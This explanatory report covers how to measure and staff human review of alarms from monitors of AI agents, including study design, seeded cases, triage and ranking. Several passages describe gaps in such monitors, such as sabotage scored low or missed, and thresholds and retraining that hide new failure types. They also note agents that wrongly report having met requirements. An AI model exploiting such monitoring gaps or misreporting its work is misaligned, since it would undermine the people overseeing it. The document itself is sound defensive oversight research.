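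*RESCUE* had no human reviewer, but its figures can be used to estimate what one would have to achieve. If a person checked each alarm before the reset, confirmed every real one without delay and rejected nine in ten of the false ones, unnecessary resets would fall to about 0.7% of successful attempts, below the 1.01% limit. But the remaining saving would be so small that each check could take no more than about a sixtieth of the effort of a reset, or one minute per alarm if a reset took an hour of someone's time.

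## Designing a study in which each expert reviews hundreds of alarms

Suppose a company hires three experts to measure the precision of its monitor. Each expert judges a different set of 300 alarms, and together they call 810 of the 900 correct, or 90%. Because all 900 judgments come from three people, they provide less evidence than 900 independent judgments would. The 90% may also depend on which alarms the experts received and what they saw before answering.

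### How much 900 judgments are worth

If one expert calls 270 of 300 alarms correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 93%. This is the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well, given chance variation in which alarms were sampled. With 810 of 900, the range would narrow to between 88% and 92%. Both calculations assume that the judgments are independent.

However, a lenient expert will confirm doubtful alarms all week and a strict one will reject them, so one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. Statisticians call such a group of judgments a cluster. The intraclass correlation measures how alike they are, as the share of all the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between clusters. If each expert makes m judgments,

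effective number of judgments = total judgments / (1 + (m − 1) × correlation)

The denominator is the design effect, which *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives for studies that sample many patients from each medical practice. With a correlation of 0.05, it is 1 + 299 × 0.05, or 15.95. The 900 judgments then provide as much information as about 56 independent ones, and the interval widens to 79–95%.

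Here, even a correlation of 0.05 means that experts' confirmation rates typically differ from the average by about seven percentage points. For example, three experts might confirm 83%, 90% and 97% of their alarms. Even the wider interval is too narrow, because its calculation assumes that the correlation is known to be 0.05, and three experts are too few to show how much experts in general differ. An interval calculated only from those three percentages would run from 73% to 100%.

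Ratings of opinion can cluster much more strongly. *The story vs the storyteller*, a study of patients' video stories about cutting down on opioids, planned to collect 1,152 ratings from 48 people. The researchers assumed that differences between raters, clips and storytellers would account for 50% to 70% of the variation, so the 1,152 ratings were equivalent to only 67 to 92 independent ones. If each of three experts rates their satisfaction with a monitor once, at the end, the study has only three satisfaction ratings, however many alarms the experts judged.

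### More reviewers or more alarms each

With a correlation of 0.05, three experts can never provide more than 60 effective judgments (3 / 0.05), even if they each judge 10,000 alarms. The table shows some alternatives, all with 90% of alarms confirmed.

| Design | Total judgments | Effective judgments | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 experts, 300 alarms each | 900 | 56 | 79% to 95% |
| 3 experts, 600 alarms each | 1,800 | 58 | 80% to 95% |
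| 9 experts, 100 alarms each | 900 | 151 | 84% to 94% |
| 30 experts, 30 alarms each | 900 | 367 | 87% to 93% |

Doubling the number of alarms each of the three experts reviews adds only two effective judgments, while dividing the original 900 alarms among nine experts nearly triples the number of effective judgments. Reviewing more alarms averages out the luck of which ones an expert received, but it doesn't reduce the effect of the expert's own leniency. Radiology researchers plan for the same limit. In a simulation model described in *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, doubling the number of cases halved the error variance but left the variance between readers unchanged.

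A study that ignores who made which judgment can look much stronger than it is. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) resampled real human ratings to find how many are needed to tell a good AI model from a slightly worse one. In one dataset, people had rated social media comments for toxicity in batches of 20. An analysis that ignored the batches needed 500 ratings to detect a difference in accuracy, while one that kept each batch together with its raters needed 2,500. The three-expert study is an extreme version of this design, with three large batches and one rater for each.

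Nine experts can be a better choice than 30, though. Each expert needs training in the definition, and a company that can find only nine qualified people would gain little from adding 21 who misread the evidence. Thirty alarms per expert are also too few to show how judgment changes over hundreds. Nine experts judging 300 alarms each would provide about 169 effective judgments and enough reviews per person to check whether judgment declines.

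### Giving several experts the same alarms

If the company assigned the alarms at random, confirmation rates of 83% and 97% would show that one expert is stricter than the other. To find out which alarms the two disagree about, and whether they would reject the same ones, both experts need to judge some alarms in common.

Hauskrecht and colleagues divided their 15 physicians into five groups of three, and each group judged its own set of alarms. In one group, pairs of physicians agreed 59% to 64% of the time on whether an alarm was useful, and in another they agreed 73% to 80% of the time. The physicians in the first group may have been less consistent, or their alarms may have been harder to judge. Having all 15 physicians judge a few of the same alarms would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

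Radiology studies often have every reader judge every case, a design that *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes as typical. Differences between readers then can't come from the cases, but three experts who each review 300 alarms would cover only 300 in total instead of 900. The evidence on this trade-off is mixed. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rankings of systems were more stable when people rated each document once than when they rated half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, with a fixed total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item can make comparisons more reproducible. Collecting more ratings per item makes more sense when opinions on each item vary a lot and the researcher wants to capture that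 variation.

A modest overlap between the experts' alarms is probably enough for estimating precision. If each of the three experts judged 240 alarms alone and all three judged the same 60 others, the study would cover 780 different alarms. If two experts agreed on 54 of the 60, the confidence interval for their rate of agreement would be about 80% to 95%. That is too wide to rank the experts, but the overlap would reveal a badly worded definition.

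### An audit with the labels in view

In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) describe a review with several features that favour agreement, which they disclose unusually clearly. Their agents solved arithmetic problems using a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. Simple rules labelled each trajectory by whether the final answer was correct, whether the agent recovered from a wrong result, whether the error mattered to the answer, and whether the agent verified the calculator's output.

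One of the researchers reviewed 90 of 180 trajectories, chosen by looking at what the rules had flagged and then adding cases to cover every kind of behaviour, including runs without a calculator error. The reviewer could see the automatic labels throughout, and for 67 of the 90 trajectories confirmed them all in one step instead of answering each question. Two other annotators later judged 40 randomly chosen trajectories without seeing any labels.

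| Agreement with the automatic label | Reviewer who saw the labels | First blind annotator | Second blind annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 67 of 67 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Agent recovered from the error | 19 of 19 | 17 of 20 | 17 of 18 |
| Error mattered to the answer | 18 of 18 | 18 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Agent verified the result | 67 of 81 | 31 of 40 | 27 of 40 |

The perfect agreement on final answers came entirely from the one-step confirmations. It held up in the blind check, probably because comparing two numbers leaves little room for opinion. The one-step confirmations may also account for all 67 agreements on verification, if each included a verification label. The reviewer would then have disagreed with the rule in all 14 other cases, and the study would contain no case in which the reviewer answered the verification question separately and agreed with the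 rule. That wouldn't show that careful review produces disagreement, since the reviewer may have used the one-step option whenever nothing looked wrong.

The verification label was also weak, despite 83% agreement. The reviewer found genuine verification in only six of the 81 trajectories, so a rule that always answered "no" would have agreed with the reviewer 75 times. The rule used in the study reported verification 16 times, and the reviewer accepted four, a precision of 25%. Kappa was only 0.29. In most of the disagreements, the rule had counted a repeated calculation as a check, for example when an agent was stuck in a loop.

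The blind annotators had the same difficulty. Their kappas with the rule were 0.28 and −0.18, and their kappa with each other was only 0.29. Hiding the labels doesn't help much if the question is hard to answer from a trajectory. On recovery, agreement with the rule fell from 100% in the first review to 85% and 94% for the two blind annotators. Visible labels could explain some of that fall, but the reviewers and trajectories also differed. The researchers had also revised the recovery rule after the first review, then checked it against trajectories that had prompted the revision. The related rule on whether the error mattered agreed with the reviewer on 14 of 18 trajectories before the change and on all 18 after it.

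The annotators also judged 60 individual calculator errors. A further rule had flagged half of them as silent corrections, in which the agent used the right value without repeating the calculation or mentioning the mistake. The other half were unflagged, which allowed Adeniji and colleagues to estimate the rule's recall as well as its precision. Precision was 87% according to one annotator and 75% according to the other, and recall was 50% and 71%, respectively. By the first annotator's labels, the rule had apparently missed ten silent corrections, but in eight of them the agent had repeated the calculation, which the definition excluded. Leaving those out would raise that annotator's estimate of recall to 83%. A short trial before the main study could have revealed the misunderstanding.

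When trajectories are long, researchers may still want to show experts a machine's opinion. For *SearchAuditor* (2026), four annotators marked the errors in failed runs that averaged 73 messages. Claude Opus 4.6 first proposed where the errors were, and the annotators checked each proposal and could change or discard it. Opus 4.6 wasn't among the models tested later, so no model was scored against labels it had helped produce. But people who start from a proposal may overlook errors it leaves out. One solution is to have experts record a verdict before they see the monitor's explanation and a second verdict afterwards. The first measures the monitor's precision, and the change between them shows how much the explanation influences the expert.

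### Repeated alarms and shifting standards

Alarms can cluster just as experts do. If 300 alarms came from 60 incidents with five alarms each, and the correlation within an incident was 0.5, they would provide only as much information as 100 independent alarms. In the extreme case where all members of a cluster are identical, there is no benefit in measuring more than one, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains.

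Some agents in the calculator study got stuck and repeated calculations over a hundred times in a run. In one set of tests, an agent used a wrong result in none of 460 cases, but those cases came from at most 30 runs. Treating related cases as independent can also change a conclusion. When the calculator's first result was wrong, the model Gemma-4-31B was 5.2 points less accurate. The interval was 0.9 to 11.3 points if the model's two attempts at each question counted as independent, but −0.1 to 11.0 when the researchers kept both attempts together, so the data no longer ruled out a zero effect.

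Reviewers' standards may also shift during the study. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the decisions of 360 experts reading mammograms from over a million women. The share of women the experts called back for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th case, and their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. Yet they found just as many cancers, so the main change was fewer false alarms.

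This is only partly reassuring, because the experts were shifting towards the usual answer, which is "healthy" in cancer screening but "confirm" in a queue where 90% of alarms are real. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, found shifts in both directions when 71 airport screeners inspected images for an hour. After the first 20 minutes, they raised fewer false alarms if one image in eight contained a threat, and more if half did. They knew the share of threats beforehand but still needed time to adjust to it. Experts reviewing alarms should therefore practise on a similar mixture of real and false alarms before their verdicts count.

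Habitual confirmation could account for the 90% in the three-expert study. If only 240 of an expert's 300 alarms were real, and the expert confirmed all of those and half of the 60 false ones, the expert would still have confirmed 270, or 90%. Researchers designing a study therefore need to include some alarms they already know to be false.

### Seeded cases at airports

Many airports test their screeners with seeded cases. A system called threat image projection inserts a prerecorded image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted an image. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain that under EU rules, screeners who detect too few of these images must retrain and pass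 a test before returning to work.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined about 1.2 million insertions of threat images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. When the images were hard enough, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was luck. The researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for someone, and reaching that took an average of 214 images. Seeded images can also become too easy. As the average detection rate passed 90%, screeners' scores bunched together, and by the last half-year even a reliability of 0.7 required 189 images.

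The formula that predicted these reliabilities also applies to smaller numbers of seeds. If r is the reliability of one test, a test k times as long has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 20 seeds instead of 100, k is 0.2 and reliability falls from 0.7 to about 0.32. If reviewers of AI agents differ about as much as screeners do, 20 seeds per person can show how the group performs but are too few to rank its members fairly.

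The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who did better on inserted images were more likely to catch the real items, but the inserted images were easier. Screeners found 79% of the real items on average, and Buser and colleagues warn against expecting someone who scores 90% on inserted images to detect 90% of actual threats. The inserted images may be easier partly because many look artificial. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 such images and judged 34% unrealistic. The share was 65% for threats inserted among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inserted in a bag.

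Seeded trajectories can have similar flaws. A researcher might insert a command that deletes a folder and forget that the agent reads files from that folder ten steps later. An expert who noticed the contradiction would know the trajectory was seeded without having judged the deletion. Real cases that other experts have already settled are safer, provided the reviewers haven't seen them before.

Seeding can also change the performance it is supposed to measure. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters, and inserting extra cases with known answers raised detection of the ordinary targets from 68.0% to 75.6%. The extra cases seemed to help by making targets feel more common, which counteracted the tendency to miss rare ones. In another experiment, they didn't improve detection of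 a letter that never appeared in them. Experts who see ten seeded data leaks may likewise get better at noticing leaks but not sabotage. The benefit also isn't guaranteed outside such experiments. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

### A protocol for nine experts

In this protocol, each of nine experts reviews 300 cases. At ten minutes per case and six hours of careful review a day, this takes each expert a little over eight days.

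| Cases for each expert | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that only this expert judges | 160 | Precision |
| Alarms that all nine judge | 40 | Agreement between experts |
| Cases that raised no alarm | 40 | Misses, and uncertainty about whether a case raised an alarm |
| Seeded real problems | 20 | Share of problems the expert confirms |
| Seeded false alarms | 20 | Share of false alarms the expert confirms |
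| Repeats of earlier cases | 20 | Consistency with the expert's own verdicts |

1. Write the definition and test it. The experts judge about 20 practice cases, discuss their disagreements and revise the wording. After that, the definition stays fixed, and the practice cases don't count.

2. Sample alarms at random within bands of the monitor's score, and limit the number from any one incident. Sampling by band ensures that the study includes enough high- and low-scoring alarms, but the results then need weighting. If 80% of all alarms score low and 75% of those are real, while 95% of the high-scoring ones are, precision is 79%. A sample with equal numbers from each band would suggest 85%.

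3. Hide the monitor's score, verdict and explanation until the expert has answered. The form should ask for the deciding step in the trajectory and allow "can't tell", with no button that confirms everything at once. Confirming an alarm then takes about as much effort as rejecting it.

4. Put the cases in a different random order for each expert. In British breast screening, both readers used to examine each batch in the same order, so any decline would affect both readings of the same woman's mammograms, as *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* points out. The trial reversed the order for one of them. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues later used its data to show that callbacks fell in both orders, so the cases themselves weren't responsible.

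5. Spread the seeds evenly over each day, and don't tell the experts how they did until the study ends. Feedback might change their standards partway through.

6. Leave several days between a case and its repeat. If experts give the same verdict on only 85% of repeats, nobody should expect them to agree with each other more often than that.

7. Record the time spent on each case. The mammogram readers got faster without missing more cancers, so speed alone isn't evidence of carelessness, but an expert who confirms a 70-message trajectory in 15 seconds probably hasn't read it.

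8. Schedule the same breaks for everyone. EU rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous inspection, but in Buser's experiment, those who worked for an hour without a break were just as accurate as those who took breaks. They did report more distress. In a later four-month field study, detection fell with time only when screeners had to inspect many images per minute.

9. Compare the first and second halves of each day, and the first and last days of the study. Look at missed problems and confirmed false alarms separately, because a shift towards the usual answer can improve one while worsening the other.

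The nine experts would give 180 verdicts on seeded problems, about 90 in each half of the day. That would reliably reveal a fall in detection from 90% to about 74%, but not a much smaller one. Adding seeds would make the comparison more sensitive but would move the mix of cases even further from that of daily review. If 90% of ordinary alarms are real, about 27% of the cases in the protocol would be harmless, compared with 10% in the normal queue, so the experts may be less inclined to confirm alarms out of habit than they would be at work. A company that wants to measure that habit should insert a few seeds into ordinary work over several months.

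### What to disclose

A company could report that the experts in the three-expert study confirmed 249, 270 and 291 of their 300 randomly chosen alarms, and that the interval for precision is 79% to 95% if the correlation within an expert's judgments is 0.05. This would be more informative than "90% precision across 900 expert judgments", which is also true. Nesen and colleagues set a good example by reporting the counts behind their 84.5% of actionable alarms, an interval of 76.8% to 90.0%, and separate results for three types of recommendation. Experts accepted 36 of 46 alarms about bundles and all 17 about substitute products. From these counts, a reader can calculate that the 100% acceptance rate for substitute products is compatible with a true rate as low as 82%.

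A report of precision and satisfaction should disclose:

- the definition the experts applied, and whether they judged actions, runs or incidents. Gao also asks for the time horizon over which an alarm counts;
- how many alarms the monitor raised, how the researchers chose the sample, and how they weighted it;
- how many experts took part, their qualifications and any role in building the monitor;
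- what the experts saw before answering, and whether they could confirm several labels at once;
- the counts for each expert and type of alarm, with intervals that allow for clustering by expert and by incident;
- agreement between experts, consistency on repeats, and how many cases they couldn't judge;
- results on seeded cases early and late in the work, and any misses among cases that raised no alarm;
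- the exact satisfaction question, when the experts answered it, and every score if there are only a few.

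## Arranging the review of alarms in daily use

In daily use, alarms keep arriving, whereas a review study ends after a fixed number of cases. A team has to decide which monitors may raise alarms, which alarms people see first, what evidence comes with them and who judges them. The choice of monitors comes first and can save the most work, because a badly placed monitor can produce thousands of useless alarms.

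### Monitors that fire on sound and faulty runs alike

An alarm is not evidence of a problem if the monitor fires as often on sound runs as on faulty ones. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which the monitored system was an unfinished set of AI agents for auditing company accounts. The system processed artificial documents in 220 runs, and in 100 of them the documents contained one planted error, such as a total that didn't add up.

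The monitors raised 10,453 alarms, 10,057 of which came from one monitor that checked whether the system's extracted values came from the documents. It raised about 46 alarms per run, whether or not the run contained an error, because a programming fault made the system read every document as an invoice. Someone needed to fix that fault rather than review the alarms one at a time.

Fixed severity rules then sent 243 alarms to people and left the rest to automatic tracking, but 220 of the 243 came from another monitor that fired exactly once in every run. The test software had counted hidden macOS files as documents, so half the expected documents always seemed to be missing. The other 23 alarms came from a monitor that sometimes did not fire. A team that counted each monitor's alarms on sound and faulty runs would have found both constant monitors before anyone read a case.

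The severity rules also rated the invoice fault as minor and kept it from human reviewers, although it prevented the monitors from distinguishing runs with planted errors from clean ones. Repairing whatever keeps setting off a monitor is therefore better than silencing the monitor. Boston and colleagues predict that the monitor's alarms would fall almost to zero after the repair, so a new alarm would be informative. They haven't tested this, and all their evidence comes from one artificial system. Before switching a monitor off for good, a team should also test it on several kinds of fault, because a monitor that is useless for one kind may be the only one that detects another.

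### Ranking instead of a single cutoff

A cutoff puts every case that scores above the threshold in the queue with equal priority, and the length of the queue changes from day to day. If the cases are ranked instead, reviewers start at the highest score and continue until they run out of time or the cases no longer seem worth reading.

*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, switched from alerts to a ranked list. Delphi checks up to five million public health figures a day for outbreaks and data errors. The alert systems it tried produced tens of thousands of alerts daily. Reviewers couldn't tell whether a string of uninteresting alerts meant a calm day or a badly set threshold, so they abandoned the alerts and went back to browsing charts by hand. The new system ranks figures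 by how far they differ from what was expected, and adds filters, maps and charts of neighbouring regions.

In a three-month trial, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as they had with the manual charts, and about five times as fast as with a bare ranked list. These figures suggest that ranking alone made them roughly 11 times as fast, and that the better display added the further fivefold gain. However, the 54-fold gain is relative to browsing charts by hand, not to working through an alert queue. There were only three reviewers, and two of them were on the team that designed the system. The reviewers made no later corrections to the events they recorded, which is reassuring, but Joshi and colleagues didn't measure how many important events went unread further down the list.

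Ranking alerts can also work worse than choosing them at random. *CT0* (2026), a report on a model for cybersecurity, used the model to rank 47,064 groups of security alerts and kept roughly the top quarter. That quarter contained only 6.0% of the groups linked to a known event. Sorting by the number of alerts in each group kept 42.4% of them, and choosing a quarter at random would have kept about 25%. The model's input included little besides the type of alert and a rough count. A team should therefore compare any new ranking with random order and with the simplest sort available before relying on it.

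### Finding the likely false alarms

A monitor's own scores may not help reviewers rank its alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from three monitors of AI agents, in four combinations of monitor and test set. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false, depending on the combination. The monitors gave real and false alarms such similar scores that no cutoff could separate them.

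The method of Yan and colleagues lists the most likely false alarms first. For each combination, it learns from 40 trajectories already verified as safe and from a set of alarms without verdicts. However, the monitor did not flag those 40 trajectories, whereas a false alarm is a safe trajectory that it did flag. A classifier trained to separate the 40 from the alarms could therefore just learn what the monitor tends to flag and repeat its mistakes. They try to prevent this in three steps.

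1. They shift the safe examples, as the monitor represents them internally, towards the boundary between unflagged and flagged trajectories. They also reduce the pressure on the classifier to rank an alarm as unsafe when it looks plausibly safe.
2. They train several classifiers, which put the alarms in somewhat different orders, and teach a final one the order on which they mostly agree.
3. They adjust that order according to how well the safe examples support each alarm and how the alarms relate to one another.

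The table shows how many false alarms each method found, averaged over three training runs. The last column shows how many a random order would find, given that 239 of the 510 alarms were false.

| Alarms reviewed | New method | Best earlier method overall | Language-model judge | Monitor's own score | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (5%) | 22.7 | 17.0 | 18.0 | 12.0 | 12.7 |
| 52 (10%) | 37.0 | 31.0 | 28.0 | 24.0 | 24.4 |
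| 104 (20%) | 65.0 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 48.7 |

At the smallest review budget, the new method found 33.3% more false alarms than the best earlier method. The monitors' own scores did no better than chance.

Even so, about four of the first 27 alarms were real, so a team couldn't safely close them unread. This is why Yan and colleagues keep every alarm active. In a larger test with 4,054 alarms, 94 of the top 200 or so were false, compared with 66 for the earlier method. That was an improvement, but most of the alarms at the top of the list were still real.

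The ranking also does little to help someone looking for real problems. If a team set aside the first 104 alarms as probably false, the precision of the remaining 406 would rise only from 53% to 57%, and the team would have set aside 39 of the 271 real alarms. The list is probably most useful for repairing the monitor, because someone who reads 27 alarms and finds 23 false ones can quickly see which harmless behaviour keeps setting the monitor off.

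### Letting an AI system triage first

A triage system, such as OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents, investigates each case and rates how urgently a person needs to see it. In about five months, OpenAI's monitor gave no case the highest severity rating, according to AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. This is reassuring only if the monitor would have recognised the most severe cases.

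*From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) directly compared clinicians with Sentinel, a language-model agent that triages the blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings that chronically ill patients take at home. For each reading, Sentinel looks up the patient's conditions, medicines and recent history, then chooses one of four levels: emergency, urgent, review within 14 days, or no issue. Six clinicians judged the same 500 readings, three to each, and a majority agreed on a level for 467.

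The next table treats emergency and urgent readings as actionable and compares Sentinel with a simpler system of fixed thresholds.

| | Fixed thresholds | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Readings flagged | 250 | 144 |
| Flagged readings that clinicians called actionable | 102 | 92 |
| Precision | 41% | 64% |
| Actionable readings missed | 2 of 104 | 12 of 104 |
| False-alarm rate | 41% | 14% |

Sentinel would have saved staff 106 reviews but led to ten more misses. It recognised 23 of the 24 emergencies, so nearly all its misses were urgent cases that could wait some hours.

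Kim and colleagues also scored each clinician against the other two who had judged the same reading, whenever those two agreed. The clinicians recognised 60.0% of the emergencies, and Sentinel recognised 97.5% of the same ones. This comparison probably overstates Sentinel's advantage. The clinicians worked from prepared summaries, typically took between 7 and 28 seconds per reading, and knew that no patient's care depended on the answer. All the researchers are affiliated with Sentinel's developer. Two doctors later re-examined the 17 cases in which Sentinel had escalated furthest beyond the majority's judgement, and after discussion they rejected none of the escalations outright. However, they could see Sentinel's reasoning, which may have influenced them.

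The 12 missed readings were among the 323 that Sentinel rated as not actionable. It marked 93 of these for review within 14 days, so staff might have found some of the 12, though late. It would have closed the other 230. Reviewing the 144 flagged readings would not have revealed the 12 to staff.

Closing alarms automatically can also hide a whole category of problem. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) presents AIDA, a language-model system that triages security alerts. On 1,247 test alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attacks, compared with 40.4% for the strongest of five existing approaches. It passed on 18.4% of the alerts for investigation, and 99.3% of those it dismissed were harmless.

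These figures imply that AIDA dismissed about seven attack alerts. According to the paper's breakdown, it missed two of 126 alerts about attackers searching a website for hidden folders, one of 94 about scans of WordPress sites, one of two about attackers gaining extra privileges, and all three about scans for running services. The last two groups are too small to prove that AIDA has a blind spot, but a blind spot in groups this small would barely change the overall 99.3%.

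A reviewer who checked a random 100 of the roughly 1,000 dismissed alerts would have about an even chance of finding none of the seven, and only a 27% chance of finding any of the three service scans. Sampling by type works better, because a team that reads every dismissed alert of a rare type and a small share of the common ones will find all three scans. This helps only with types that the alert rules already distinguish, so some of the sample should still be random. Mixing the dismissed alerts into the ordinary queue unmarked prevents reviewers from assuming that they are harmless.

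Another approach is to call in a person whenever the automated verdict is doubtful. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of agents that use tools, sends a trajectory to human review if its automated judges reach materially different verdicts or lack confidence, or if the evidence supports more than one interpretation. Cases where the judges confidently make the same mistake would still be closed without human review, which is another reason to keep the random checks.

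### Evidence that a reviewer can check quickly

Reviewers also need to see the right part of a long trajectory. *BLINDSPOT* includes a template that shows them the rule at issue, the disputed steps, the agent's actions, and the state of the system before and after. The before-and-after comparison is especially useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's account of what happened. The template also lists the automated judges' verdicts, which would be better hidden until the reviewer has answered.

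A clearer display can help people find facts. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people questions about long agent runs, such as which files the agent had produced or how it had spent its time. With a display that separated reasoning, tool requests and results, they took 90 seconds per question, compared with 145 on an older display, and accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. Part of the gain in accuracy is due to one person who scored 50% on the older display. These questions could be answered from the record, but someone reviewing an alarm also has to judge whether the agent's behaviour was acceptable.

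In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave participants a task closer to that judgement. Twelve employees of a large technology company each checked eight answers from a web-browsing agent, half of them wrong, and decided which were correct. For four answers, participants saw the usual record of text and screenshots. For the other four, they saw a new display that also listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, stated the agent's assumptions, and linked all of these to the relevant steps.

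| | Usual record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48, which could easily be chance. The published averages also imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. They caught errors faster, but not more of them, and were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

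The marks beside the requirements may have contributed to this. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so when the agent wrongly concluded it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Some participants also accepted wrong answers because the agent's plan seemed reasonable. A summary of an alarm can mislead in the same way if it repeats the monitor's reasoning in a tidier form. Reviewers can check the summary independently if each statement links to a record that the agent didn't write, such as a list of changed files.

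Supplying missing facts may improve judgement more than rearranging facts that people already have, as the experiment by Hossain and colleagues also suggests.

AI monitors can benefit from organised evidence too. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), fixed rules group an agent's actions by task and link each to its source, without a language model writing any summary. Eight models then looked for decisions that a user should check. In real coding sessions, seven of the eight were better at identifying the decision the user later objected to when the actions were grouped this way, mostly by small margins. Sun and colleagues offer only five illustrative cases for human reviewers, so for now the method has more support as part of automated triage.

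Shorter alarms may also help when time is tight. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, had 114 people watch four simulated drones while a voice assistant announced problems. One version of the assistant left out what the listener already knew, saying "battery low" when the listener expected a particular drone's battery to fail. People using it detected more problems, and sooner, than those who heard every problem described in full. That version also chose which problems to mention, so the improvement can't be attributed to the wording alone. In a written queue, a reviewer who has just read nine alarms from one incident might need only the new information in the tenth, but a colleague starting the next shift would need a full account.

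### Organising the reviewers

Better evidence won't help a reviewer who has stopped reading it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires, and they list ways for employers to counteract this. Theirs is a position paper that reports no trial, and it takes most of the measures from research on other kinds of automation. The table lists these measures, along with limits on workload, beside the evidence from earlier sections.

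| Measure | Evidence with AI agents | Evidence from other work |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on reviews per shift | A simulation, and weaker results from testers who had answered 50 or more prompts | Mammogram readers called back fewer women later in a session but found as many cancers |
| Breaks | No known trial | Airport screeners were as accurate without breaks for an hour, but more distressed |
| Rotation between tasks | No known trial | A recommendation based on research into automation |
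| Separating the reviewer from the beneficiary | No known trial | A principle of job design |
| Seeded cases | One dangerous command per tester, used for measurement | Routine use at airports |
| Watching review time | Programmers who missed a silent defect had spent about half as long on the task | Mammogram readers sped up without missing more cancers |

A limit on alarms per shift needs a rule for what happens when more arrive. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk. When the queue exceeds it, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Without such a rule, reviewers tend to fit in the extra alarms by spending less time on each. Someone with six hours for review can give 36 alarms ten minutes each. If 50 arrive and the reviewer clears them all, the average falls to about seven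 minutes, but the manager can't tell this from the empty queue.

Rotation moves people between alarm review and other work. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI to keep the expertise their verdicts depend on. A security engineer, for example, might spend two days a week investigating systems directly. Rotation leaves gaps in people's knowledge of recent incidents, which makes good handover notes more important.

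The review of an alarm can be kept separate from anyone who gains from dismissing it. An engineer whose release will be late if the agent stops has a reason to call the alarm false, but may also know better than anyone why the agent changed a setting. One solution is to ask the engineer for the facts and have somebody else judge the alarm.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for three signs that reviewers are paying less attention: their review times shrink while their approval rate stays the same, they disagree with the agent less and less, and they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. None of these proves carelessness, since a reviewer may have become quicker with practice or may have a queue of mostly false alarms. Review time that no longer depends on the case is a stronger sign. A reviewer who spends two minutes on a trajectory of 15 steps and two minutes on one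 of 150 has probably not read the longer one in full.

These signs are best used to decide when to offer a break or check someone's work with a few seeded cases. As Mitchell and colleagues warn, the same data can become a tool for workplace surveillance, and people change their behaviour to suit whatever their employer measures. Reviewers who know that short times count against them can leave cases open for longer.

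### Feeding verdicts back into the monitor

Reviewers' verdicts can be used to improve a monitor as well as settle individual cases. Suppose a team groups its alarms by score and finds that only 5% of those between 0.6 and 0.7 are real. If it has decided that a review isn't worthwhile below 10%, it can raise the threshold to 0.7. But nobody then reads the cases in that band, so if the company gives its agents a new model and many real problems start scoring between 0.6 and 0.7, the team won't learn of it from the verdicts. Unless the team keeps reading a small random sample of the cases below the threshold, it will see evidence for raising the threshold but little for lowering it.

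Joshi and colleagues describe a related problem. When a team adjusts alerts to match what reviewers expect, the system increasingly finds the kinds of event reviewers already know about and misses others. The same could happen with a monitor of AI agents. Suppose it gives data leaks high scores and sabotage middling ones, so reviewers confirm many leaks and see hardly any sabotage. If the team then retrains the monitor on the reviewers' verdicts and treats every run that raised no alarm as harmless, the monitor learns to give sabotage even lower scores.

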